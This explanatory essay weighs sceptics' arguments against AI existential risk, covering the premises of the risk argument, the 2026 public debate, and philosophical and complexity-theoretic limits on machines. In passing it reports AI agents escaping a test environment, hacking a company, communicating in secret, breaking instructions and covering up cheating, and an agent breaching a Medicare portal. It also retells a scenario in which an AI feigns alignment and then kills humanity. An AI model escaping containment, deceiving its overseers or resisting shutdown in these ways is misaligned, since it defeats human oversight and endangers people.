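# Are the dangers of strong AI overstated? The arguments from its limits, its goals and its control

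## What is the warning about strong AI, and what do sceptics deny?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. It is now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though people who say "AGI" often mean only the human level. The level above that is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. For decades, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that such machines could escape human control and that humanity might die out as a result. Many others reject the warning, for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Mostly specialists debated the question until the autumn of 2026, when it reached television news and the United States Congress.

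### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle popularised the phrase "strong AI" in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and really understands things, rather than only simulating understanding. Searle thought this false, and argued against it with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who manipulates Chinese symbols by rule without understanding them. Today the phrase concerns only what a machine can do.

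Suppose a system proves theorems, writes software and plans a break-in to a computer network better than any person, but has no inner life. It is strong AI in the current sense but not in Searle's. The warning depends on a system's abilities, not on whether it has a mind, because a program that empties a bank's accounts does the same damage whether or not it experiences anything. People still confuse the two senses. *AI Risk Skepticism*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), lists "AI can't be conscious" among the common objections to the warning, but on its own this objection does not weaken the warning.

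### The risk argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the reasoning behind the warning step by step before they turn to its critics. It comes down to five premises:

1. People will build strong AI.
2. Strong AI will gain decisive power over people, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster and faster.
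3. It will pursue goals, in the sense that it will choose actions because they lead towards some outcome.
4. Those goals will conflict with human interests.
5. People will fail to stop it.

If all five hold, the result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Extinction is a further step, and the argument normally concludes only that it is possible. The standard term, existential risk, covers both human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Swoboda and colleagues narrow it to extinction because they think that is what most parties to the dispute have in mind.

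The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving it, and so on. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the fullest early case that such a machine's goals need not resemble ours and that it would resist correction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell emphasised in 2019 how hard it is to say what we want, using the example of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and could no longer eat. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the starkest conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

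The later premises depend largely on two claims, both of which critics dispute. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The stock example is the "paperclip maximizer", a brilliant system whose only goal is more paperclips, which Singal mentions in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* to illustrate harm without malice. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. For example, a system that works on theorems and one that schedules ships both need electricity and computers, and neither can finish its task if someone switches it off. Together, the claims are meant to explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might come into conflict with people, who use the same resources and can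 switch it off.

The scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the premises. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped write it. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) retells its darker ending as an example of a genre he has long doubted. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It hands out cures and wealth while covering the prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030, when the remaining people have become an obstacle, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Neither hatred nor consciousness plays a part in the story. The fifth premise holds because nobody sees a reason to intervene while intervention could still work.

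### Misuse by people

The risk argument concerns machines that act against people. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse as a separate path to catastrophe, alongside accidents. Their example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than the known ones. The system had no aims of its own that clashed with anyone's, and any harm would have come from whoever made the chemicals.

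The danger of misuse therefore depends on much less than the five premises, and a person can fear it while rejecting the risk argument altogether. Yampolskiy points out that someone could deliberately build a malevolent AI, and calls this the strongest argument against scepticism. It refutes anyone who thinks AI cannot be dangerous, but it is weaker against a more careful sceptic. Although a hostile designer would supply the conflicting goals of premise 4, the machine would still have to gain decisive power and people would still have to fail to stop it.

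### Which premise each sceptic denies

A sceptic here is anyone who rejects at least one of the five premises, though many sceptics worry about AI for other reasons. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, says in a remark Yampolskiy quotes that doomsday scenarios are long chains of ifs, and that one failed link "would negate the apocalypse". He is right that one failed link would defeat a proof of catastrophe. But many of those who give the warning claim only that the chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore, and to rule out that chance a sceptic has to be quite sure that some particular link fails.

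Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a cosmologist at the University of New Hampshire, rejects the first step of the argument. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote in November 2026, in a post quoted by Common Dreams. She sees the danger in the people who own the technology. Strictly speaking, her denial covers only superintelligence and doesn't rule out human-level machines.

Pinker disputes premise 2. In a passage quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026), he objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through clever people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models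 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass us. That reply supports premise 1 better than premise 2, because a machine could be more intelligent than any person and still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two self-described proponents of technological progress, disputes premise 3. It doubts that AI is close to consciousness or to acting on its own motivations. Its test case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked a company that hosts AI models. The essay grants that the agents communicated in secret, broke their instructions and covered up their cheating, but finds little sign of volition in this. Premise 3, however, requires only that the system steers towards outcomes, not that it has volition in the essay's rich sense, and such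 behaviour is at least evidence that it can steer towards outcomes over the length of one task.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligent system, but denies premise 4. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues cite, she said she did not believe such a system would disregard human values, including the view that killing everyone is wrong.

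The leading opponents of premise 5 are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their 2025 essay for AI Snake Oil, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they hold that this takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They expect keeping AI under control to become a growing share of people's work. They also expect society to have time to adapt. Narayanan told the podcast host Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that so many bottlenecks lie between a rise in capability and its effects on society that those effects will take decades. He says he is not an AI sceptic, and he does not doubt the importance of the technology, which he compares to electricity.

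Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, questions the step from the five premises to extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) asks readers to assume that a superintelligence exists and has a motive to kill everyone, and then to explain how every human would die. He says he has never seen anyone on the other side address that question with sophistication. Someone could accept his argument and still fear a permanent loss of control.

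Another complaint, that the warning misdirects attention, denies none of its premises. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of existential threats as a diversion by people heavily invested in AI companies. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes a related charge about an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal, arguing that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. This complaint could be right even if all five premises were true, so evidence about machines alone cannot settle it.

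Yampolskiy also uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can make AI safe, in theory or at least in practice. Despite the label, such a person accepts the risk argument, and thinks that premise 5 is true and that no amount of work will make it false.

### Sceptics against one another

These sceptics disagree about superintelligence. Prescod-Weinstein says it is not coming. Narayanan and Kapoor call the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Marcus thinks machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, rates today's systems more highly. According to Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he has argued that something like AGI may already be here. Kaplan nonetheless calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk", mainly a product of science fiction, and ranks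 it with an alien invasion.

So new evidence can refute one sceptic's argument without affecting another's. A machine that surpassed the best human minds in every field would refute Prescod-Weinstein but not Marcus, who expects such a machine. If Prescod-Weinstein is right, sceptics don't need Mitchell's hope that a superintelligence would share our values. Counting sceptics is therefore a poor way to judge the warning, because they reach the same conclusion by different arguments, and each argument has to hold up on its own.

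### Earlier catalogues of scepticism

AI researchers doubted the warning before the current systems existed. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on the long-term future of the field, which Yampolskiy quotes as expressing overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. His own 2021 survey sorts the objections into six groups (priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and a miscellany). The technical group is the largest, with thirteen entries ranging from "superintelligence is impossible" to "we can always just turn it off". A frequent objection at the time was that superintelligent machines were hundreds if not thousands of years away. None of the 2026 sceptics described above relies on such a long delay, and when Narayanan speaks of decades he means the effects on society.

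These surveys are useful lists of the objections but weak tests of them, because they start from the conclusion that the objections are mistaken. Yampolskiy compares risk denial to climate change denial, although he concedes that "skepticism" is a fair word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, since they do not exist and nobody can test them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classify each objection by the kind of "mistaken thinking" they believe it involves. They answer Shermer's point about long chains of ifs by saying that AI already does harm and will do more as it grows more sophisticated. That answers somebody who thinks AI is harmless, but it hardly addresses Shermer's point. Part of the problem is that the sceptics left the cataloguing to their opponents. Swoboda and colleagues found scepticism mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social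 media, with few scholarly papers that developed it systematically.

### The public dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This was his personal estimate, though some coverage attributed it to the company. In posts that Rediff's *Top AI Researcher Resigns From Anthropic, Alleges Reckless Race To Superintelligence* (2026) quoted, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Marcus answered within two days that a decade of doom talk had mainly made the AI companies richer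 and more powerful. Later that month Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate and argued that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He also admitted, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. Alexander published a rebuttal on 6 October. The next day the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the industry had imposed the extinction story and that journalists had barely asked where it came from. Pinker replied to Alexander again, at much greater length, on 23 November. In late November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by renewing their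 calls for a ban on superintelligence. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency". The columnist who noted this in TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* wrote that he had seen no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI would wipe out life on earth, but acknowledged that he does not work in AI.

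## Does a machine need a mind to be dangerous?

A machine that lacks understanding, a body or mathematical insight could still be dangerous, unless the lack stops it from doing something it would need to do to cause harm, such as planning ahead or getting hold of money and computers. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s that a digital computer can never think as people do. Some conclude from this that it can never threaten us, but they would also need to show that it can't do something that causing harm requires. Some of the arguments predict that a machine will fail at particular tasks, which people can check, while others concern only what a machine is.

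### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, criticized the claims made for a program, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, although the story doesn't say. The program could answer such questions too, because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI concluded that the machine literally understood the story.

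Searle responded by imagining himself doing the computer's job:

1. He sits alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, but he does not know this.
3. He also has a rule book in English. By following it he can match characters to other characters purely by their shapes, and work out which ones to hand back.
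4. The people outside read what he hands back as answers, and the rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.

A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks in the room, so it does not understand Chinese either. He argued that a program supplies only syntax (rules for arranging symbols), and that no amount of syntax adds up to semantics (what the symbols mean). He believed that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial one might think if it had a brain's causal powers. In a later passage that New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes, he compared this to an artificial heart, which needs no muscle tissue but has to pump blood, something a computer model of a heart does not do.

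The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still would not know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

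Several philosophers think that memorising the rules settles nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, one of them, David Cole, imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The replies would not be Searle's, and his memories and beliefs would play no part in producing them. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, so his ignorance of the language is no evidence that nobody does. Cole's point seems right. It leaves open whether there is any understanding in the room, whereas Searle claimed to have shown that there is none.

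The robot reply holds that if the computer were put inside a robot with a camera and arms, and could walk about and hammer nails, its symbols would connect with the things they stand for. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the legs, but he knows none of this and goes on matching shapes. He also thought the reply conceded that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols.

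Searle's Chinese room can do the same things whether or not it understands Chinese. He stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, and when he imagines the room inside a robot, the robot can still move its legs. If he is right, the robot hammers without knowing what a nail is, but it is just as dangerous to a person whose hand is in the way.

### Searle on Bostrom

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books and dismissed the idea of computers rising up by themselves and killing everyone as "not a real danger". He granted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious. But he argued that a superintelligence could destroy us out of malice only if its malice were real, which would require consciousness. Computers have no beliefs or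 desires, he said, so they cannot set out on their own to destroy us. He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight.

Searle applied the same reasoning to chess. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), he denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess, because it was not conscious of playing. But a chess program can beat people without wanting to, in any sense of "wanting" that Searle would accept, and its opponents have to worry only about how good its moves are. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, adds a case from finance. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in forty-five minutes and lost 440 million dollars, though it had no wish to harm the firm.

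Searle's reasoning is weakest where it assumes that a superintelligence would destroy us only out of malice, which Bostrom never assumed. In a footnote that MIRI cites, Bostrom said it was irrelevant to his concerns whether such a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. Stuart Russell, whom MIRI also quotes, says the danger comes from the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal. A system that maximises some quantities will often push quantities its instructions leave out to extreme values. For example, a system told to maximise a factory's output might drain the river that cools the machines, without any ill will towards the people downstream.

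Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, says that Searle has things backwards, since the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Hibbard is a little unfair to one sentence he quotes, where Searle calls behaviour irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong. Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and the inner processes may well be what counts for that, though they are not what counts for human survival.

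The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* that a program can form new purposes and not only carry out its programmers' purposes, which a supporter of Searle might deny. He grants the Chinese room argument and supposes that computers have no real desires. They can still have "z-desires" (the z is for zombie), which are internal states that play the role desires play in us. For example, a chess program plays many games against itself and adjusts the values it gives to different positions. It may come to value having both rooks on the c-file when the pawns stand in a certain way, and will then steer its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström thinks that a superintelligence could form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way. The chess example shows only that it would not need real desires to do so.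 Whether it would form that particular aim depends on what goals such a system would have.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agreed with Searle in a letter to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know. But he pointed out that artefacts "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform people at more and more tasks, partly because people have rearranged the world to suit the machines. He thought the pressing question was what machines can achieve as a result.

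A machine's lack of understanding would protect people if some ability it needs to be dangerous, such as planning over months or deceiving a government, required real understanding and could not be imitated well enough without it to get the same results. The Chinese room supports neither claim, since Searle begins with a man who imitates a Chinese speaker perfectly. MIRI concedes that consciousness might be necessary to plan as well as people do, because nobody knows what problem it evolved to solve. But in that case, a machine that planned that well would be conscious and no less dangerous.

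### Dreyfus and common sense

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, raised a different objection, and anyone could notice if it were wrong. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) argued that people's bodies, needs and tasks shape what they perceive, so they don't start from neutral facts. Someone who walks into a kitchen hungry notices the bread and the hot stove and ignores the pattern on the tiles. The programs of the time had to start from separate facts and calculate which ones mattered, and they got bogged down as the number of facts grew.

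The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one form of this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. When a robot moves a box into another room, a person takes for granted that the walls are still the same colour and that everything else is where it was. A program needs some way to represent all this, and the list of things that have not changed has no obvious end.

Dreyfus also thought that programmers could not give the machine a list of goals to help it tell which facts are relevant, because human needs are too indefinite to list. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before he met her, yet afterwards he sees his earlier life as lacking her. Such needs become definite only as people satisfy them. Dreyfus held that a digital computer, which moves through a series of determinate states, cannot reproduce this even in principle. He did not rule it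 out for an artificial agent with a body and with components sufficiently like ours.

Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote in the preface to Dreyfus's book that Dreyfus ended up criticizing computers more for lacking a body than for lacking a mind. He added that new evidence, including evidence from AI itself, might one day confirm or refute this position. Dreyfus's view implies that a digital computer without a body will go wrong wherever nobody has specified in advance which facts are relevant, as in open conversation. Dreyfus was right about programs that relied on explicit rules, which did go wrong in such situations.

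Large language models are harder for Dreyfus to explain. They learn patterns from enormous amounts of text rather than following rules of common sense that someone has written out, so his argument against rules doesn't apply to them. But they are still digital machines and most have no body, so his claim about what is possible in principle does apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 such models could write college-level essays and computer programs and pass entrance exams for law and other professions. It is hard to see how a system that can't tell what is relevant could do that. A follower of Dreyfus can reply that the models get their sense of relevance from the people who wrote the text, and that describing a kitchen is easier than cooking in one. Both points may be true, but a model that gets its common sense from other people's writing can still write a convincing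 email to a bank.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay that rejects the possibility of AGI, cites a more recent failure. In August 2025, Google's Gemini model got stuck in loops on problems it could not solve and produced messages that looked like despair. The essay attributes this to a lack of self-awareness, arguing that a person would have felt their own ignorance and admitted it. This is poor evidence for a limit in principle, because it concerns a fault in one product and because part of the explanation came from Gemini itself, an odd source for anyone who denies that it knows its own states.

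One part of Dreyfus's case supports the fear of AI. He quotes Satosi Watanabe, a researcher in pattern recognition, who said that a man has values while a machine has objectives. People have objectives too, but their wider values can overrule them, whereas a machine's objective is final. Dreyfus and Watanabe both saw this as a reason machines would fall short of human intelligence. But it is also close to what Bostrom fears, a capable system with a fixed objective and no wider concerns that would make it stop.

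### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English-speaking castaways, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

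The octopus, posing as B, handles small talk with A well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only send the sort of vague praise that B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here. They define meaning as a relation between the forms of language and what speakers intend to convey, and they hold that a system can't learn that relation from form alone.

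The octopus is in much the same position as the man in Searle's Chinese room, except that Bender and Koller expect the octopus to be found out, and Searle's man never is. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Today's chatbots give usable advice about bears and sticks. Their success does not refute a claim about form alone, because they learn from far more descriptions of bears and of people in trouble than two castaways could send, and many also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. But somebody who fears strong AI has no reason to care whether it learned from text alone. And if Bender and Koller's defenders say that a machine which gives good advice every time still grasps no meaning, their position becomes Searle's, and it no longer limits what the machine can do.

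### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Mathematical logic seems to offer a firmer limit on performance. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of elementary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He showed how to construct such a statement, which amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that this sentence is true, and so can do something that no machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

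Against Professional Philosophy sets out a careful version, which concerns statements that some computation never halts. Here, a machine is sound if it never proves a false statement of this kind.

1. Suppose that a machine, M, proves exactly the statements of this kind that an ideal human mathematician, H, can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if M is sound, there is a true statement, G, that M cannot prove.
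3. H can see that M is sound.
4. H knows that if M is sound then G is true, and concludes that G is true.
5. H has now established a statement that M cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.
6. M could have been any machine, so no machine matches H.

Critics mostly attack step 3. M's theorems are, by supposition, H's own, so to see that M is sound, H would have to establish that H never goes wrong. Mathematicians cannot do this, because they make mistakes, sometimes in the axioms themselves. Gottlob Frege's second volume on the foundations of arithmetic was already at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his system led to a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem also shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs either, so anyone who assumes that they can is already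 assuming that they are not machines.

Without step 3, H can claim only that if M is sound, then G is true. A machine with ordinary arithmetic can prove that conditional too, so the human has no advantage. A machine can also add a system's consistency as a new axiom, as people do when they decide to trust the system. The enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence, but the machine can do the same again, and a single program can list the theorems of every system in the resulting series.

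Penrose replies that people can correct their errors by reflection, and that mathematicians must be able to see that a method of proof preserves truth before they can reason at all. Against Professional Philosophy finds this reply powerful, though it concedes that the case depends on strong assumptions about ideal mathematical insight. But step 3 requires H to know that no errors remain, and correcting errors as they turn up does not establish that.

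If Lucas and Penrose are right, a machine could not prove certain statements that an ideal mathematician could. This is a small handicap. The machine might still outdo every living mathematician on the problems they work on, and the handicap would hardly hinder it in designing a virus.

### Limits on being and limits on doing

Robert Hanna, an independent philosopher in Canada, still defends a limit in principle. In *The Myth of AI, The Future of Human Intelligence*, Hanna (2026) maintains that no digital technology will ever equal the mental powers of rational human animals. He gives ten arguments, including Searle's, Dreyfus's and one from Gödel. He also notices that Searle's followers hold that all thinking is conscious, while Dreyfus's hold that some skilled thinking is not. This conflict has let engineers put off the problem of consciousness while they keep getting better at imitating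 the skills. Hanna answers that even the most unreflective skill is conscious and depends on a living body.

A simple way to test any of these arguments is to ask whether its defenders would have to give it up if a machine performed perfectly. Searle would not, because he assumes perfect performance. His Chinese room argument is about what a machine is and sets no limit on what it can do. Hanna could likewise keep his claim that a mind requires an organism. Dreyfus would have to give up his claim if a digital computer without a body showed ordinary common sense. Bender and Koller would have to give up their prediction about the bear but could keep their definition of meaning. Lucas and Penrose do claim a limit on what machines can do, but a contest could not easily settle it, because they compare machines with an ideal mathematician, and no such person exists.

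Several of Hanna's other arguments concern performance. He says that digital systems cannot read certain illegible or nonsensical texts that people can read, and in some circumstances cannot tell left-handed objects from their right-handed mirror images. These claims can be tested, but a machine that failed both tests could still be dangerous. He also says that people can carry out operations that no algorithm can. That would matter more if true, but nobody has shown a person reliably doing so. Finally, he claims that no digital system can turn false input into true output. Error-correcting codes routinely recover the right message from a corrupted one, so he must mean some deeper kind of improvement, and he would have to say what a machine could not do without it.

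Hanna still considers the technology dangerous. He points out that nuclear and biological weapons are not intelligent either, yet they could kill everyone. He fears that people who believe in superintelligent computers will put computers in charge of missiles and drones, and he wants a ban on all giant AI experiments.

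## Is there a mathematical proof that human-level AI cannot be built?

Nobody has proved that human-level AI is impossible, although several researchers have claimed to. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a program with human abilities could exist, but argues that nobody could find it by training a machine on examples, because the search would take far too long. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that the brain is too complex for anyone to model mathematically. If either argument worked, it would refute the first premise of the warning about strong AI, that people will build it. The argument from Gödel's theorem, even if it worked, would show only that machines cannot prove certain statements.

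### Problems that take too long

A computer could solve some problems in principle but would need more steps than it could take in the lifetime of the universe. Whether a problem is practical to solve depends on how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger. Plus' *What's your problem* describes a simple way to sort a list of numbers by comparing each one with every other. For n numbers this takes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for a hundred numbers and about half a million for a thousand. A computer can do this easily.

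Some scheduling problems quickly become too large to solve by trying every option. Roney-Dougal (2026) describes a factory that has three identical machines and receives eight jobs of different lengths. To find the schedule that finishes earliest, a computer can try all 3⁸, or 6,561, ways to assign the jobs to machines in an instant. But every extra job triples the number of ways. Twenty jobs give about 3.5 billion, and a hundred give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that tried a billion billion of these every second would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe to try them all.

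Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³, and intractable if no method does. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. An example from the University of Illinois' *Intractable problems* is guessing a password. Anyone can check a guess by typing it in, but there seems to be no quick way to find the right one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

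NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and the experts are right, no method is fast on every example of it, but many examples may still be easy. For example, the factory's problem is NP-hard, yet it is easy if every job lasts a whole number of minutes and none takes more than an hour. An ordinary computer can then find the best schedule for a hundred jobs by keeping a table of the running times that the machines could reach, instead of trying every way of sharing out the jobs.

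### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues argue against the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI, by which they mean human-level AI that can draw on any belief to solve any new problem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build such a system from examples of what people do. They make the task easier by assuming that the data contain no errors, that Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and that there is a suitable program small enough for the available memory.

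Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the maximum length of a situation. Ingenia can't record what people do in every possible situation, because there are too many. According to the University of Salzburg's *What is Intelligence?*, 34 bytes of memory, enough to store 34 characters of plain English text, have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

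The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B(s) is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of guessing a human-like behaviour, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat that chance. The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n², then guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time and Ingenia's algorithm has to succeed only 1.0001 per cent of the time. Ingenia also needs only a small chance of finding such an algorithm.

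To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a supply of examples, each of them a string of binary digits with the label 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of a limited size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which. The proof then goes as follows:

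1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning, whatever distribution the examples come from.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that comes out on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise nothing of that size could beat chance. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the learning method would have found something better than chance.
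5. This is a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so the learning method cannot exist.

A 2022 result by Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, assuming that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem in NP. This assumption is slightly stronger than the usual one that P and NP differ, and both are unproved. That is not a great weakness, because the encryption that protects bank accounts relies on even stronger assumptions.

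Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They call today's systems "decoys", which seem human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. Their public statements go further. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, van Rooij calls AGI "impossible", and her co-author Olivia Guest says there will never be enough computing power to create it with machine learning.

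Van Rooij and colleagues have a good case against anyone who says that AGI is inevitable. To support that claim, someone would need a procedure that is bound to find a human-level system in a realistic time, and nobody has shown that they have one. But to claim that AGI is impossible, van Rooij and colleagues need a proof that every attempt to build it will fail.

### Is human behaviour arbitrary?

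Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any distribution that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof depends on this because it gives the learning method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves say has no special connection to human cognition. A method could learn human behaviour very well, as Ingenia wants, and still be useless on those examples, so there would be no contradiction.

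So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a small, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have long accepted this. A cryptographic hash function, for example, is quick to compute, but it scrambles its input so that someone who has seen many inputs and outputs cannot predict the next output. Most human behaviour has much more structure. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs contain regularities that random dots do not.

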